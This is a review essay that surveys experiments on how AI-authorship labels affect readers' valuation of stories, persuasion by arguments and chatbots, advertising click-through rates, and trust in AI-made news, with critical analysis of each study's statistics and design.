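Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, recruited 654 Americans online in December 2024 and gave each a 50-cent bonus that they could spend on a story. Everyone first read a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown and was told that the unpublished story they were about to read was representative of his writing. GPT-4 had actually written it. Half of the participants were told nothing more, so they had good reason to think the story was Brown's. The other half read that ChatGPT had written it.

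The story follows a professor who is struggling with his novel and gets an email from a student who used AI to come up with ideas for an assignment. Participants read up to the point where he begins his reply, then made two bids for the ending, one in money (up to the whole bonus) and one in work (up to six minutes of typing out a text). They rated the story only after bidding.

The bids followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists use to measure willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something. The computer draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price, which may be well below the bid, and reads the ending. If the bid is lower, the participant pays nothing and doesn't read it.

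Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader. If she bids 20 and the price is 12, she pays 12 cents and gains 8 cents in value. If she bids only 10 and the price is 15, she misses an ending she would happily have bought. If she bids 30 and the price is 25, she pays 25 cents for something worth 20. Her bid never sets the price, so she gains nothing by bidding more or less than the ending is worth to her. Economists call a method with this property incentive-compatible.

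If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, a reader who values the ending at $v$ and bids $b$ gains on average

$$\frac{1}{50}\int_0^b (v-p)\,dp = \frac{vb - b^2/2}{50}$$

which is largest when $b = v$. With $v = 20$, an honest bid earns 4 cents on average, and a bid of 10 or 30 earns 3. So the method does reward honesty, but at these stakes a careless bid costs about a cent.

The table shows the average for participants who thought Brown was the author, and how far the AI label moved it.

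| Measure | Brown as author | Change with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Money bid | 18.0 cents | −0.2 |
| Work bid | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 |
| Time spent on the first half | 162 seconds | −4 |
| Narrator sounds authentic (0–10) | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Deserves a top literary journal (0–10) | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| Atmospheric (0–10) | 6.8 | −0.6 |
| Creative and original (0–10) | 6.2 | −0.5 |

The money bids differed by about 1%. Unlike the changes in the four ratings, the changes in bids and reading time could easily be due to chance. The label's effect on an index of all seven ratings was −0.28 standard deviations, close to the average in the creative-writing experiments by Raj and colleagues.

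Afterwards, participants said whether they would have bid differently if the story had been labelled as human-written instead of AI-written, or the reverse. Most (61.9%) said no, and 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. Their most common reason was that human writing is more meaningful, followed by concern for writers' livelihoods. Those who said they would pay more rated the AI-labelled story about half a standard deviation lower, yet their bids were almost the same under both labels. In the Bowdoin Orient's *Creative machine* (2026), Abel says the lack of any difference in bids really surprised the pair. In a summary for the economics institute that published the paper, Abel and Johnson conclude that many consumers seem unwilling to back their beliefs with money.

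That conclusion goes further than the data. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid only about 4.8 cents more. If ratings carried over to bids at that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would lower the average bid by about 1.3 cents, and an experiment of this size would miss a drop that small more than four times in five. For the 36.6%, the larger drop in ratings predicts a fall of about 2.4 cents, which is also too small to detect with about 240 people. The results therefore fit a label that has no effect on bids and one that lowers them as much as the ratings predict equally well.

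The experiment rules out a drop in bids for the AI story of more than about 3 cents, or a sixth of the average bid. That limit may be a little too low, because the bidding slider started at a preset value, which could have pulled both groups' bids towards the same number.

There are also hints that the groups read differently. When asked who had said a certain line, 86% of the people who thought Brown was the author remembered, compared with about 80% of those who saw the AI label. Abel and Johnson also had participants do some of the typing they had bid. Those in the AI group typed more words, which the researchers take as a sign that they weren't dissatisfied with the story. This evidence is weak because the difference halves and is no longer statistically significant once extreme scores are capped.

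### Whether a label weakens an argument

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label also makes readers harder to convince, using 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an argument of about 100 words for one of four claims, such as that colleges should pay athletes salaries, and rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no author.

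Gallegos and colleagues report that agreement rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with none, and chance could explain the differences. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it. Because the AI label didn't significantly lower these ratings, the study doesn't show that people are persuaded by text they rate lower. The label described the AI as an expert, which most AI labels don't, and that may be one reason ratings didn't fall.

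The researchers counted 92% of the participants who saw a label as believing it. That figure is generous, because it includes people who doubted the label only after a question raised the issue. Excluding the disbelievers widened the gap between the human and AI labels from 1.0 to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Even in the full sample, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with the AI label reducing the message's effect by up to 2.9 points, about a quarter of the human-labelled message's effect. Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

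The estimated effect was almost zero, however, when the comparison was text with no label (0.11 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0). This comparison is more relevant to a labelling law, because human writing would normally carry no label.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults, sampled at random from postal addresses, an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of the participants, the article ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a 5-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy, but it didn't detectably change their support for it. Because every participant read the article, the study couldn't measure whether the article itself increased support for the policy. If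 it didn't, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with misleading AI images on social media. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims but hardly changed how likely people said they were to share or like it. Both measures were survey answers, so the study doesn't show what people would actually have shared.

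All these texts came from models of 2024 or earlier. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with it live about a policy it had instructions to promote. Support rose by 12.6 points when the chatbot carried no label and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. The label added little information, since 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot.

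A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a particular position and hide that it was trying to persuade. The label alone had made no difference to the shift, but adding the instructions halved it to 6.3 points.

A warning can also change what people think of an AI without much reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who read that a chatbot tends to flatter its users trusted it a little less and said they were less likely to return, but the warning did little to weaken the influence of its advice. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a misleading AI-written article swayed readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A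 warning beforehand lowered their general trust in AI text but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the false claims did.

### Experiments in which the label did matter

Other researchers have found that AI labels reduce persuasion, and the disagreement is partly about what they measured. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, participants rated arguments about health, finance and politics as less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. But a person can call an argument weak even after it has changed their mind, and Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier research in which ratings of political messages poorly predicted which ones changed people's views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the labelling penalty as a common finding, but also describes an experiment in which people thought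 an AI adviser less competent and were just as willing to follow or share its advice.

This can't explain everything, because two teams used nearly the same method to measure belief change and got different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people name a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held, then discuss it with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

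Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who had negative attitudes to the vaccine. They expected the AI label to help because people might feel less judged by a machine. But participants' confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. The supposed person was described as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so the advantage doesn't seem to have come from expertise.

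Ballot and colleagues suggest that their topic mattered more to participants personally, and that the public may have become warier of chatbots. Both explanations are plausible, but the difference could also come from whom they excluded. They removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of everyone told that they were, and had no reason to remove anyone comparable from the AI group. People who saw through the deception may also be harder to persuade. In the extreme case where none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average drop with the human label would have been about 9 points, much closer to 7. Boissin and colleagues kept the doubters in their main analysis and got the same result without them.

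Comparing "AI" with a "human expert" mixes the effect of being human with the effect of being an expert. *Artificial Influence?* describes an experiment in which 1,690 Americans, each holding at least one false or unsupported belief, talked to ChatGPT believing that it was ChatGPT, an expert or another survey participant. ChatGPT was more persuasive as a supposed expert than as a supposed fellow participant, but under its own name it did no better than the supposed participant. The "expert" label made no such difference in Boissin and colleagues' study, possibly because they never said outright that the expert was human.

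Whether a label gives people a reason to suspect the source's motives may predict its effect better than whether it mentions AI. Participants in the COVID-19 study thought the AI less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap, although they reported it after the conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's own political side made it less persuasive, even though the chatbot was instructed to stay truthful. These results, like the halved effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group, suggest that a plain AI label has little effect on most readers because it gives them no information about the text's purpose.

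### Why ratings and behaviour differ

Rating a text is free, and it lets readers express their opinion of AI in general. Paying costs something, so people often say they value a thing more highly than their spending shows. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's 2023 pooled analysis of 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. In that analysis, AI sources were less effective than humans at changing what people said they would do, but no less effective at changing what they did. Given its date, most of the systems it covered were much simpler than current chatbots.

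However, people's choices sometimes favour AI less than their ratings do. In the empathy experiments, people rated the AI's replies higher but still chose a human's more often, so it isn't safe to assume that aversion has little effect on what people choose. Whether a person wrote the text matters more to someone who wants sympathy than to someone who wants to know how a story ends.

The type of text probably matters for beliefs too. Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o for statistics and expert quotations, and they suspect that labels have unusually little effect on such messages because facts persuade people regardless of who collects them. Labels may matter more for stories, which were less persuasive with an AI label in Chu and Liu's experiments. The studies used different measures, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

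Participants in Abel and Johnson's experiment also bid in private, using an anonymous slider. Outside the experiment, people may give novels as presents, discuss them with friends or post about them. Abel and Johnson note that some readers may pay extra for human writing to show others their values, which participants could not do with an anonymous bid.

The most serious limit, which Abel and Johnson acknowledge, is that participants bid halfway through the story. By then they had met the professor and might want to know what he told his student, whoever wrote the ending. They had also agreed to read the story for pay before they saw any label, so people who would never start an AI story had little chance to avoid it. Abel and Johnson reply that participants could have skimmed from the first line but didn't. However, skimming a story in a paid survey is very different from choosing not to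 start one. The nearest evidence on that choice comes from advertising, where disclosing AI use reduced clicks, according to MediaCat UK.

Outside an experiment, price matters as well as authorship. Abel and Johnson held the range of prices constant and varied the author, but AI text costs almost nothing to produce, so a bookshop could charge much less for it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers preferred the fine-tuned AI excerpts when they didn't know who had written them. They call it an open question whether that preference would survive disclosure, but they expect that some customers would knowingly choose the AI book if it were cheap enough. Even if a label cut willingness to pay for AI text by a sixth, the largest drop consistent with the story experiment, it would not protect a human author from a competitor selling at half the price.

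Lasting changes in belief are just as uncertain. The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions minutes after a single message or chat. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that ran much longer and never told people that AI was involved. If undisclosed AI messages barely change political views over two months, labelling them can't reduce their influence by much, and a shift of 10 or 13 points in a survey is a poor guide to the effect of either the text or the label in ordinary life.

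## Marketing and advertising text

Advertisers can measure how well a text works by counting clicks, so the evidence on marketing includes large tests in real campaigns. When the source isn't mentioned, AI-written ads now usually do about as well as human ones. The effect of labeling ads as AI-made is much less settled. A label raised responses by nearly half in one live campaign and was associated with nearly a third fewer clicks in another, while a test of video ads detected no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team compared and counted. Most of the largest tests are of images, not text.

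### Professional writers against GPT-4

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, compared GPT-4 with ten professional writers from the consulting firm Accenture, which helped fund the work. Each professional wrote two texts of under 100 words, one advertising a product such as an air fryer and one for a campaign such as getting people to recycle. They wrote their first text without AI. Before writing the second, they saw GPT-4's version, which they could edit or use for inspiration. GPT-4 wrote all ten texts alone, then again after seeing a professional's version. The researchers kept its first answer each time.

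Each of the 1,203 raters saw ten texts of a single kind. They imagined being the seller, scored their satisfaction with each text from 1 to 7, and said how much of a $1,000 budget they would pay to use it. About a third were told nothing about who wrote the texts, and another third were told exactly how the texts were produced. The researchers used only true labels, but they can use the uninformed group to separate favouritism toward human writing from a penalty for AI writing.

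| Writer | Satisfaction, source unknown | Change when raters knew the source | Change in willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 4.93 | +0.09 | +20% |
| Professional with GPT-4's draft | 4.95 | 0.00 | +11% |
| GPT-4 alone | 5.29 | −0.05 | −1% |
| GPT-4 with a professional's draft | 5.23 | +0.08 | +13% |

Raters who weren't told the source scored GPT-4's texts about 0.3 points higher than the professionals', and would typically have paid about 25% more for the texts GPT-4 wrote alone. The professionals did no better with GPT-4's draft than without it, so they seem to have edited out whatever the raters liked. They came closer to GPT-4 on product ads. Zhang and Gosline think this is because much of a product ad is standard description, and the professionals kept more of GPT-4's wording there.

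When raters knew the source, they rated the professionals' unaided work higher and GPT-4's about the same. GPT-4's work still had the higher rating, at roughly 5.24 against 5.02. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour human work but are not averse to AI work. Of the eight changes in the table, only the two in the top row were statistically significant.

That conclusion is probably right that the human label brings a bonus, but too confident that the AI label brings no penalty. Texts that GPT-4 wrote from a professional's draft gained 0.08 points from their label, almost exactly what the professionals' texts gained, yet the conclusion treats only the professionals' gain as favouritism. The estimated label effect of −0.05 for texts by GPT-4 alone is also uncertain enough that the true penalty could be about 0.15, which would be larger than the human bonus.

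Even the 0.09 bonus could easily be due to chance. In the paper's simpler tests, the gap of 0.36 between GPT-4's texts and the professionals' was 5.65 standard errors, so one standard error was about 0.06. If the same standard error applies here, 0.09 is only about 1.4 standard errors. The other measures are better evidence for the bonus. With the human label, raters were willing to pay more and were 0.26 points more interested in the products. Only one measure moved clearly against AI, when GPT-4's campaign messages became slightly less persuasive after being labeled as AI-written (5.07 to 4.88).

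The last third of the raters learned at the start that the texts came from top professionals, GPT-4 or both, but not who wrote which text. Their satisfaction with the professionals' texts was 4.80, slightly lower than among raters who knew nothing about the sources. Zhang and Gosline take this as evidence that the human label's effect doesn't come simply from leading people to expect competent writing. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because these raters also had reason to suspect that any given text came from AI.

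The raters also took the role of the seller and spent no real money, so their answers are a better guide to what a client would accept from an advertising agency than to what shoppers do.

### A label that drew more clicks

He, Huang and Meng ran the test in *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?* on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. In May 2023, 134 employees of a company wrote copy for a new shampoo brand, half alone and half with ChatGPT running GPT-4. ChatGPT also wrote copy by itself. The researchers paid to show each text to about 48,000 users. Some posts opened with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had written the copy, either independently or together with humans.

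Without labels, all three kinds of copy got a response from about 0.25% of the people who saw them. Labeling the copy raised responses by 48% for the "ChatGPT alone" label (from about 126 per post to 186) and by 31% for the joint label.

The increase in responses does not prove that shoppers like AI ads, because a "response" could be a like, a comment, a click on the purchase link or a tap to see the rest of the post. Weibo shows only five lines of a post on a phone, and the increase came mostly from taps to expand the text. Likes did not clearly increase. So the label made people curious, at a time when ChatGPT was about seven months old. The label also took up part of the five visible lines, which may have hidden more of the ad and given people more reason to tap.

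The field test has two other limitations. Weibo banned labels on posts written by ChatGPT several days into the test, leaving only 46 posts labelled "ChatGPT alone" and 36 with the joint label. The test also included no posts labelled as human-written, because such a label would have looked odd on Weibo.

The human label appeared in a survey in which 1,055 people scored the copy from 1 to 5 on qualities such as creativity and on whether they would buy the product.

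| Copy by | No label | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| Human and ChatGPT | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| ChatGPT | 3.68 | 3.79 |

Every label raised the scores, including the human one. He and colleagues call the gains for ChatGPT a "positive disclosure effect", but the human label raised scores at least as much (0.15 against 0.11), so the survey doesn't show that people valued AI authorship specifically. They may simply have liked knowing who wrote the copy. Among the labelled copy in the survey, the joint work was rated highest, but on Weibo the joint label drew fewer responses than "ChatGPT alone", which suggests that the copy people are most curious about isn't always the copy they like best.

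Curiosity about ChatGPT has probably faded since 2023. In January 2026, researchers at Peking University registered a trial on the same questions about ad copy, *Consumer Responses to Disclosing AI Involvement in Advertising Content Creation*. It should help show whether any of the Weibo effect has lasted.

### AI copy in live campaigns

Tests without labels show how quickly the quality of AI copy changed. *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019, updated after the test) reports that in spring 2020, machine-written search ads on health topics drew about 28% fewer clicks than human-written ones. When a program rephrased the human ads, the new versions got 32% more clicks than the originals. When it rephrased the machine-written ads, they roughly matched the original human ads. The test covered only 20 ads, but it suggests that early AI copy performed well below human copy.

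*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared ads made by pairs of people with ads made by people working with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The ads ran on X for 20 days and received 7,546 clicks from 4.9 million impressions (times an ad was shown). The click-through rate, the share of impressions that led to a click, was 1–2% lower in relative terms for the human–AI teams, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The ads included images as well as text, so the result isn't a pure test of copy.

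*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports a similar tie in a simulated choice where people could click on the ad they preferred. The ads were tailored to readers' personalities, and the AI's ads received 51% of the clicks. The AI's ad clearly did better than the human's among neurotic readers (25% of all clicks against 17%), while the human's did better among readers who are open to new experiences (32% against 26%).

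Professionals don't seem to gain from letting a language model write the first draft. In a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan, described in *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), experts and novices wrote ads that ran on major social media platforms. Some used a language model as a ghostwriter that drafted the ad, and others used one as a sounding board that commented on their own draft. Ads by experts who used the ghostwriter got fewer clicks than ads by experts who worked without AI. Novices who used the sounding board caught up with the experts.

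Zhang and Gosline's professionals did no better or worse with a GPT-4 draft, but both studies suggest that having a professional edit AI copy may not be the best arrangement. A company with a good copywriter and a good model might do better to have each write complete versions and run the best one.

Specialised systems may do better than a general chatbot. *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* (*Marketing Science*, 2026) describes a system that guides its writing with keywords from top search results and the advertiser's web pages. In field experiments with a software company and a business school, its ads got more impressions, clicks and conversions (visitors who do what the advertiser wants, such as buying) than ads by human writers, GPT-4 and Gemini. Each click may cost more, though, so an advertiser with a fixed budget could end up with fewer visitors despite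 a higher click-through rate.

The strongest commercial case for AI copy may be where no human would have written anything. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online shop that used a language model to write separate search ads for thousands of keywords. In the larger test, of 10,000 keywords, the new ads appeared 8% more often on phones and 12% more often on computers than the shop's template-based ads.

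That gain is over a template, so it doesn't show whether the model writes better than a person. But a template was the shop's realistic alternative, since hardly any company would pay a copywriter for 10,000 variations. In the first test, on 3,000 keywords, about 10% of the model's ads didn't match the products on the page they led to. A human writer would probably make that mistake less often, and customers would notice it whether or not the ads were labeled as AI-written.

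### Images that look like AI

The largest field tests are about pictures. They are only indirect evidence about text, because a shopper can often suspect an AI picture at a glance but has far fewer clues in a single line of ad copy.

For *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) worked with Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as NBC News. In 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2. The data covers more than 16 billion impressions, but the comparison between AI and human images uses only about 370 million of them, or 2%. Exner and colleagues looked for "sibling" ads, launched by the same advertiser on the same day, for the same product and in the same campaign, some with an AI image and some with an image the advertiser had uploaded. They found 4,633 such ads from 202 advertisers, and viewers saw no AI label on any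 of them.

In the raw figures, people clicked on 0.76% of the AI impressions and 0.65% of the human ones. In comparisons between sibling ads only, the AI images got about 4% fewer clicks, which could easily be chance.

The average hid a difference between AI images. The researchers paid five people per image to judge whether it looked human-made or AI-made, and turned the answers into a score $s$ from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-made). They then estimated how much an AI image changes the log-odds of a click compared with a human image that has the same score:

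$$\text{effect of an AI image} = 0.287 - 0.518\,s$$

Because clicks are rare, a small change in log-odds is close to a percentage change in clicks. At $s = 0$, the formula gives about 33% more clicks for the AI image, and at $s = 1$ about 21% fewer. The two kinds of image get equal clicks at a score of about 0.55. The average AI image scored 0.49, so there was hardly any difference overall.

Exner and colleagues think people react badly when they sense that AI made an image. That is plausible, but advertisers chose the images, so how artificial they looked was not randomly assigned. An image with lurid colours or garbled lettering may put people off because it's ugly, whoever made it. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for colour, contrast and similar features, which makes ugliness less likely to be the full explanation. Newer image generators should produce fewer pictures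 that look AI-made, so more advertisers should now be on the favourable side of the break-even point.

The same data includes a little evidence on text, since Taboola's tool could also write captions with GPT-3.5. Its captions did not perform detectably better or worse than human ones, but the estimate is so imprecise that it's consistent with anything from about 40% fewer clicks to a third more. GPT-3.5 is also now a very old model.

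### How much a label costs

Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose ran ads for beauty products on Google's display network and tested the effect of labels disclosing AI involvement. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) reports that ads with images made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while human ads modified by AI did no better than the originals. Disclosing AI involvement reduced effectiveness by up to 31.5%.

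The 31.5% is easy to misread as the effect of adding a label to an AI ad. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the comparison is with unlabelled human ads. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, from a company that sells AI advertising tools, gives the underlying click-through rates:

| Ad | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Human-made, no label | 3.73% |
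| Fully AI-made, no label | 4.44% |
| AI involvement disclosed | 2.56% |

If the last figure applies to the fully AI-made ads, the label reduced their click-through rate by 42% (from 4.44% to 2.56%). The reduction was closer to 31% for the AI-modified ads, which did about as well as human-made ads when unlabeled. The label would then have a much larger effect here than in the creative-writing experiments, where it lowered ratings by about 6%.

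But the test was small by advertising standards. The researchers spread 105,999 impressions over ten versions of the ad, or about 10,600 each if they split them evenly. In a comparison of two versions that size, the 19% advantage has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Images did best when AI also designed the product's packaging, which a real company could copy only by changing the package it sells.

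In August 2026 the IAB, a trade body for digital advertising, used this figure in its guidance to argue against labelling every AI ad, as PPC Land (2026) reports. But the figure comes from one campaign for beauty products, with labels on its images, which is weak evidence for a rule about all advertising, especially text.

Patil and Rice's *Is that your best effort?* (2026) combined eight studies, some with data from Meta and some experimental, and found that disclosing AI use lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*. MediaCat doesn't give the rate without disclosure, so the relative size of the effect is unknown. A fall of 2.23 points would be impossible from Taboola's average rate of 0.71%. It would mean losing 60% of clicks if the rate started at the beauty ads' 3.73%, and 11% if it started at 20%, which might occur when an experiment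 asks people to choose whether to click.

The direction of the result is easier to use than its size. People who saw the disclosure thought the ad had taken little effort and assumed the product was poor. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker for ads that stressed machine efficiency. This pattern also fits what Carney and colleagues found on TikTok, where signalling effort reduced the negative effect of disclosure.

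### A test in which labels cost nothing

TV Technology's *Study* reports a 2026 experiment in which MediaScience, an advertising research company, showed video ads to 900 Americans. The ads had either no label or one of four AI labels: text in the first three seconds, text from seconds four to six, text throughout, or an icon throughout. None of the labels significantly changed which brand people chose, how well they remembered the ad or how much they liked it.

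MediaScience ran the study with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and with MediaPET.ai, MediaScience's own platform for making video ads with AI. The coverage mentions no outside sponsor, so MediaScience presumably paid for it. When MediaScience (2025) launched the platform, it promised ads as effective as premium ones at a fraction of the cost. A company that sells AI ads has an interest in showing that labels do no harm. The university institute's involvement reduces this concern, but the interest is still a reason to look closely at what the test could have detected.

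The MediaScience study could not have reliably detected a small penalty for AI-labelled ads. If its 900 participants were split evenly, each group had 180 people, and a comparison of that size would miss a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations, the average in the creative-writing experiments, nearly four times in ten. A bigger problem is that many viewers never took in the label. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports that 49% of viewers noticed that AI was involved when shown the strongest label, compared with 36% when shown no label. (TV Technology gives the same numbers as memory scores, probably by mistake, since they match the rises in AI awareness that it reports.) The strongest label therefore made only about 13 more viewers in 100 aware of the AI. If only those viewers marked the ad down, a penalty of 0.24 would shrink to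 about 0.03 across the whole group, far too small for a study of 900 people to detect.

The result is still useful to an advertiser whose labels will be equally easy to miss, but it's weak evidence about what happens when people read the label.

### Why the results differ

The position of the label probably explains a good deal of the difference between the Weibo and MediaScience results. On Weibo, the label was the first thing people read, while in the MediaScience test it was a detail in a moving picture. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) tracked where people looked and found that AI labels attract attention early and pull it away from the ad's message. Labels that people saw before the ad did more damage to their attitudes than labels that came later. Google has added a panel called "How this ad was made" that people reach through a menu on the ad. Few people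 are likely to open it, so this kind of disclosure should do advertisers almost no harm, but it also gives the public almost no information.

The wording of AI labels also matters. Kerim and colleagues found that the more automation a label suggested, the less authentic the ad seemed. In a small Swedish interview study that MediaCat describes, people aged 18 to 30 trusted video ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than fully AI-generated ones, which they called cheap and lazy.

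Kunz, Le and colleagues tested AI disclosure labels on ads in four experiments with about 1,175 people. Participants found ads that clearly explained what AI had done more credible than ads with a vague label, and liked them more. The gain in credibility roughly doubled when the ad also had a badge indicating an assessment under the EU's AI Act, but shrank to about zero when the company presented its openness as its own initiative. The experiments compared labels with each other, so they don't show that a clear label is better than no label, which matters to a company deciding whether to label its ads voluntarily.

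The effect of an AI label depends on the product, and beauty ads would be an especially hard case. A photograph of someone wearing make-up is partly evidence of what the make-up does, and a label removes that evidence. A label on a sentence about a shampoo's ingredients removes much less, since shoppers never took the sentence as a recording of anything. Similar reasoning applies to Patil and Rice's result for handmade goods and to the heartfelt sales messages that provoked moral disgust when customers believed AI had written them. In both cases, using AI undercuts what the seller is offering. Ordinary product copy should therefore suffer less from a label, which would fit Zhang and Gosline's finding of no clear penalty. But the tests with the largest losses used images, and nobody has compared the same labels on text and images in one campaign.

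Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. People scrolling past a banner can easily ignore it, so even a slight distaste for AI may be enough to keep them from clicking. Paid participants watch the whole video and then answer questions about the brand, so a slight distaste is unlikely to show in their answers. Clicks are also an imperfect measure. On Weibo they rose because people were curious, and in the Taboola data, AI images had no detectable effect on the share of clickers who went on to buy.

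Mobilocard compares two spring 2026 surveys of Americans' opinions on AI in advertising. In Gallup's, 62% of adults, and 73% of those under 30, called it unacceptable for a business to create people or voices with AI. In a survey by FreeWheel, an advertising technology company with its own stake in AI, only 10% disliked the AI ads it asked about. Gallup asked people to judge the practice, while FreeWheel asked them to judge ads. An AI label draws viewers' attention from the ad to the practice, so a prominent label may bring reactions closer to Gallup's result, while one that people overlook should leave them closer to FreeWheel's.

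## News and journalism

Someone who reads that the council has voted to close a school usually can't check whether it's true. They rely on a reporter having attended the meeting or phoned someone who did, and on the newspaper printing a correction if the reporter got it wrong. Readers of a shampoo ad depend less on the writer, because they know the company wants to sell shampoo and can test the ad's claims by using the product.

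The Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2025), a yearly survey of 48 markets by a journalism research centre at Oxford University, asked people how the media could earn more trust. The most common complaint was that news outlets push their own agenda. People also wanted journalists to verify facts before publishing, show where claims come from, correct mistakes more prominently and spend more time investigating powerful people. A language model can easily write in a neutral tone, but it's harder to see how it could be held accountable for a mistake.

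Some evidence suggests that readers care about human authorship separately from accuracy. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. It asked how they expected news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, to compare with news by a human journalist. The scores are the share who expected more of a quality from AI news minus the share who expected less. People expected AI news to be about as accurate (−2 points) and as unbiased (+1), but much less trustworthy (−19). If trust were only a prediction about accuracy, the two scores should be close. In the 48-market survey, the accuracy score is lower (−8), but the trustworthiness score is still well below it (−18).

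The missing factor could be having someone to blame for errors, though neither survey covered that, or it could be suspicion about publishers' motives. People most expected AI to make news cheaper (+39), and Simon and colleagues conclude that, to some extent, people think AI will benefit publishers more than readers.

### How comfortable people are with AI news

Simon and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they were with news made in four ways. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 21% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% for news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a journalist. More than a third didn't say they were comfortable even with fully human news, so some of the resistance to AI news may be resistance to news in general. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings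 of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that only 37% of people said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the survey began asking in 2015.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, adding Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that the share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI was again 12%.

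Comfort with AI-made news varies widely between countries. In the 2025 Digital News Report, 44% of Indians were comfortable with news made mostly by AI, compared with 11% of people in the UK. The figure was 10% in both Belgium and Finland, according to ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it*. In the six-country survey, the gap between comfort with human news and comfort with AI news was widest in the UK and Denmark and narrowest in Japan and Argentina. These surveys use online panels of about 2,000 people per country, and Simon and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of 2 points or less, so the UK, Belgium and Finland are effectively tied.

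The Reuters Institute found that people are more comfortable with AI news in countries where more of them get news from chatbots (18% a week in India, 3% in the UK). But comfort hasn't risen over time as more people have started using AI. In the six countries, the share of people who use generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports 51% for 2026. Comfort with fully AI-made news was 14% in 2024, 12% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, though the 2026 figure includes the three new countries. India and the UK probably differ in comfort for reasons other than familiarity with AI, such as how their media cover technology.

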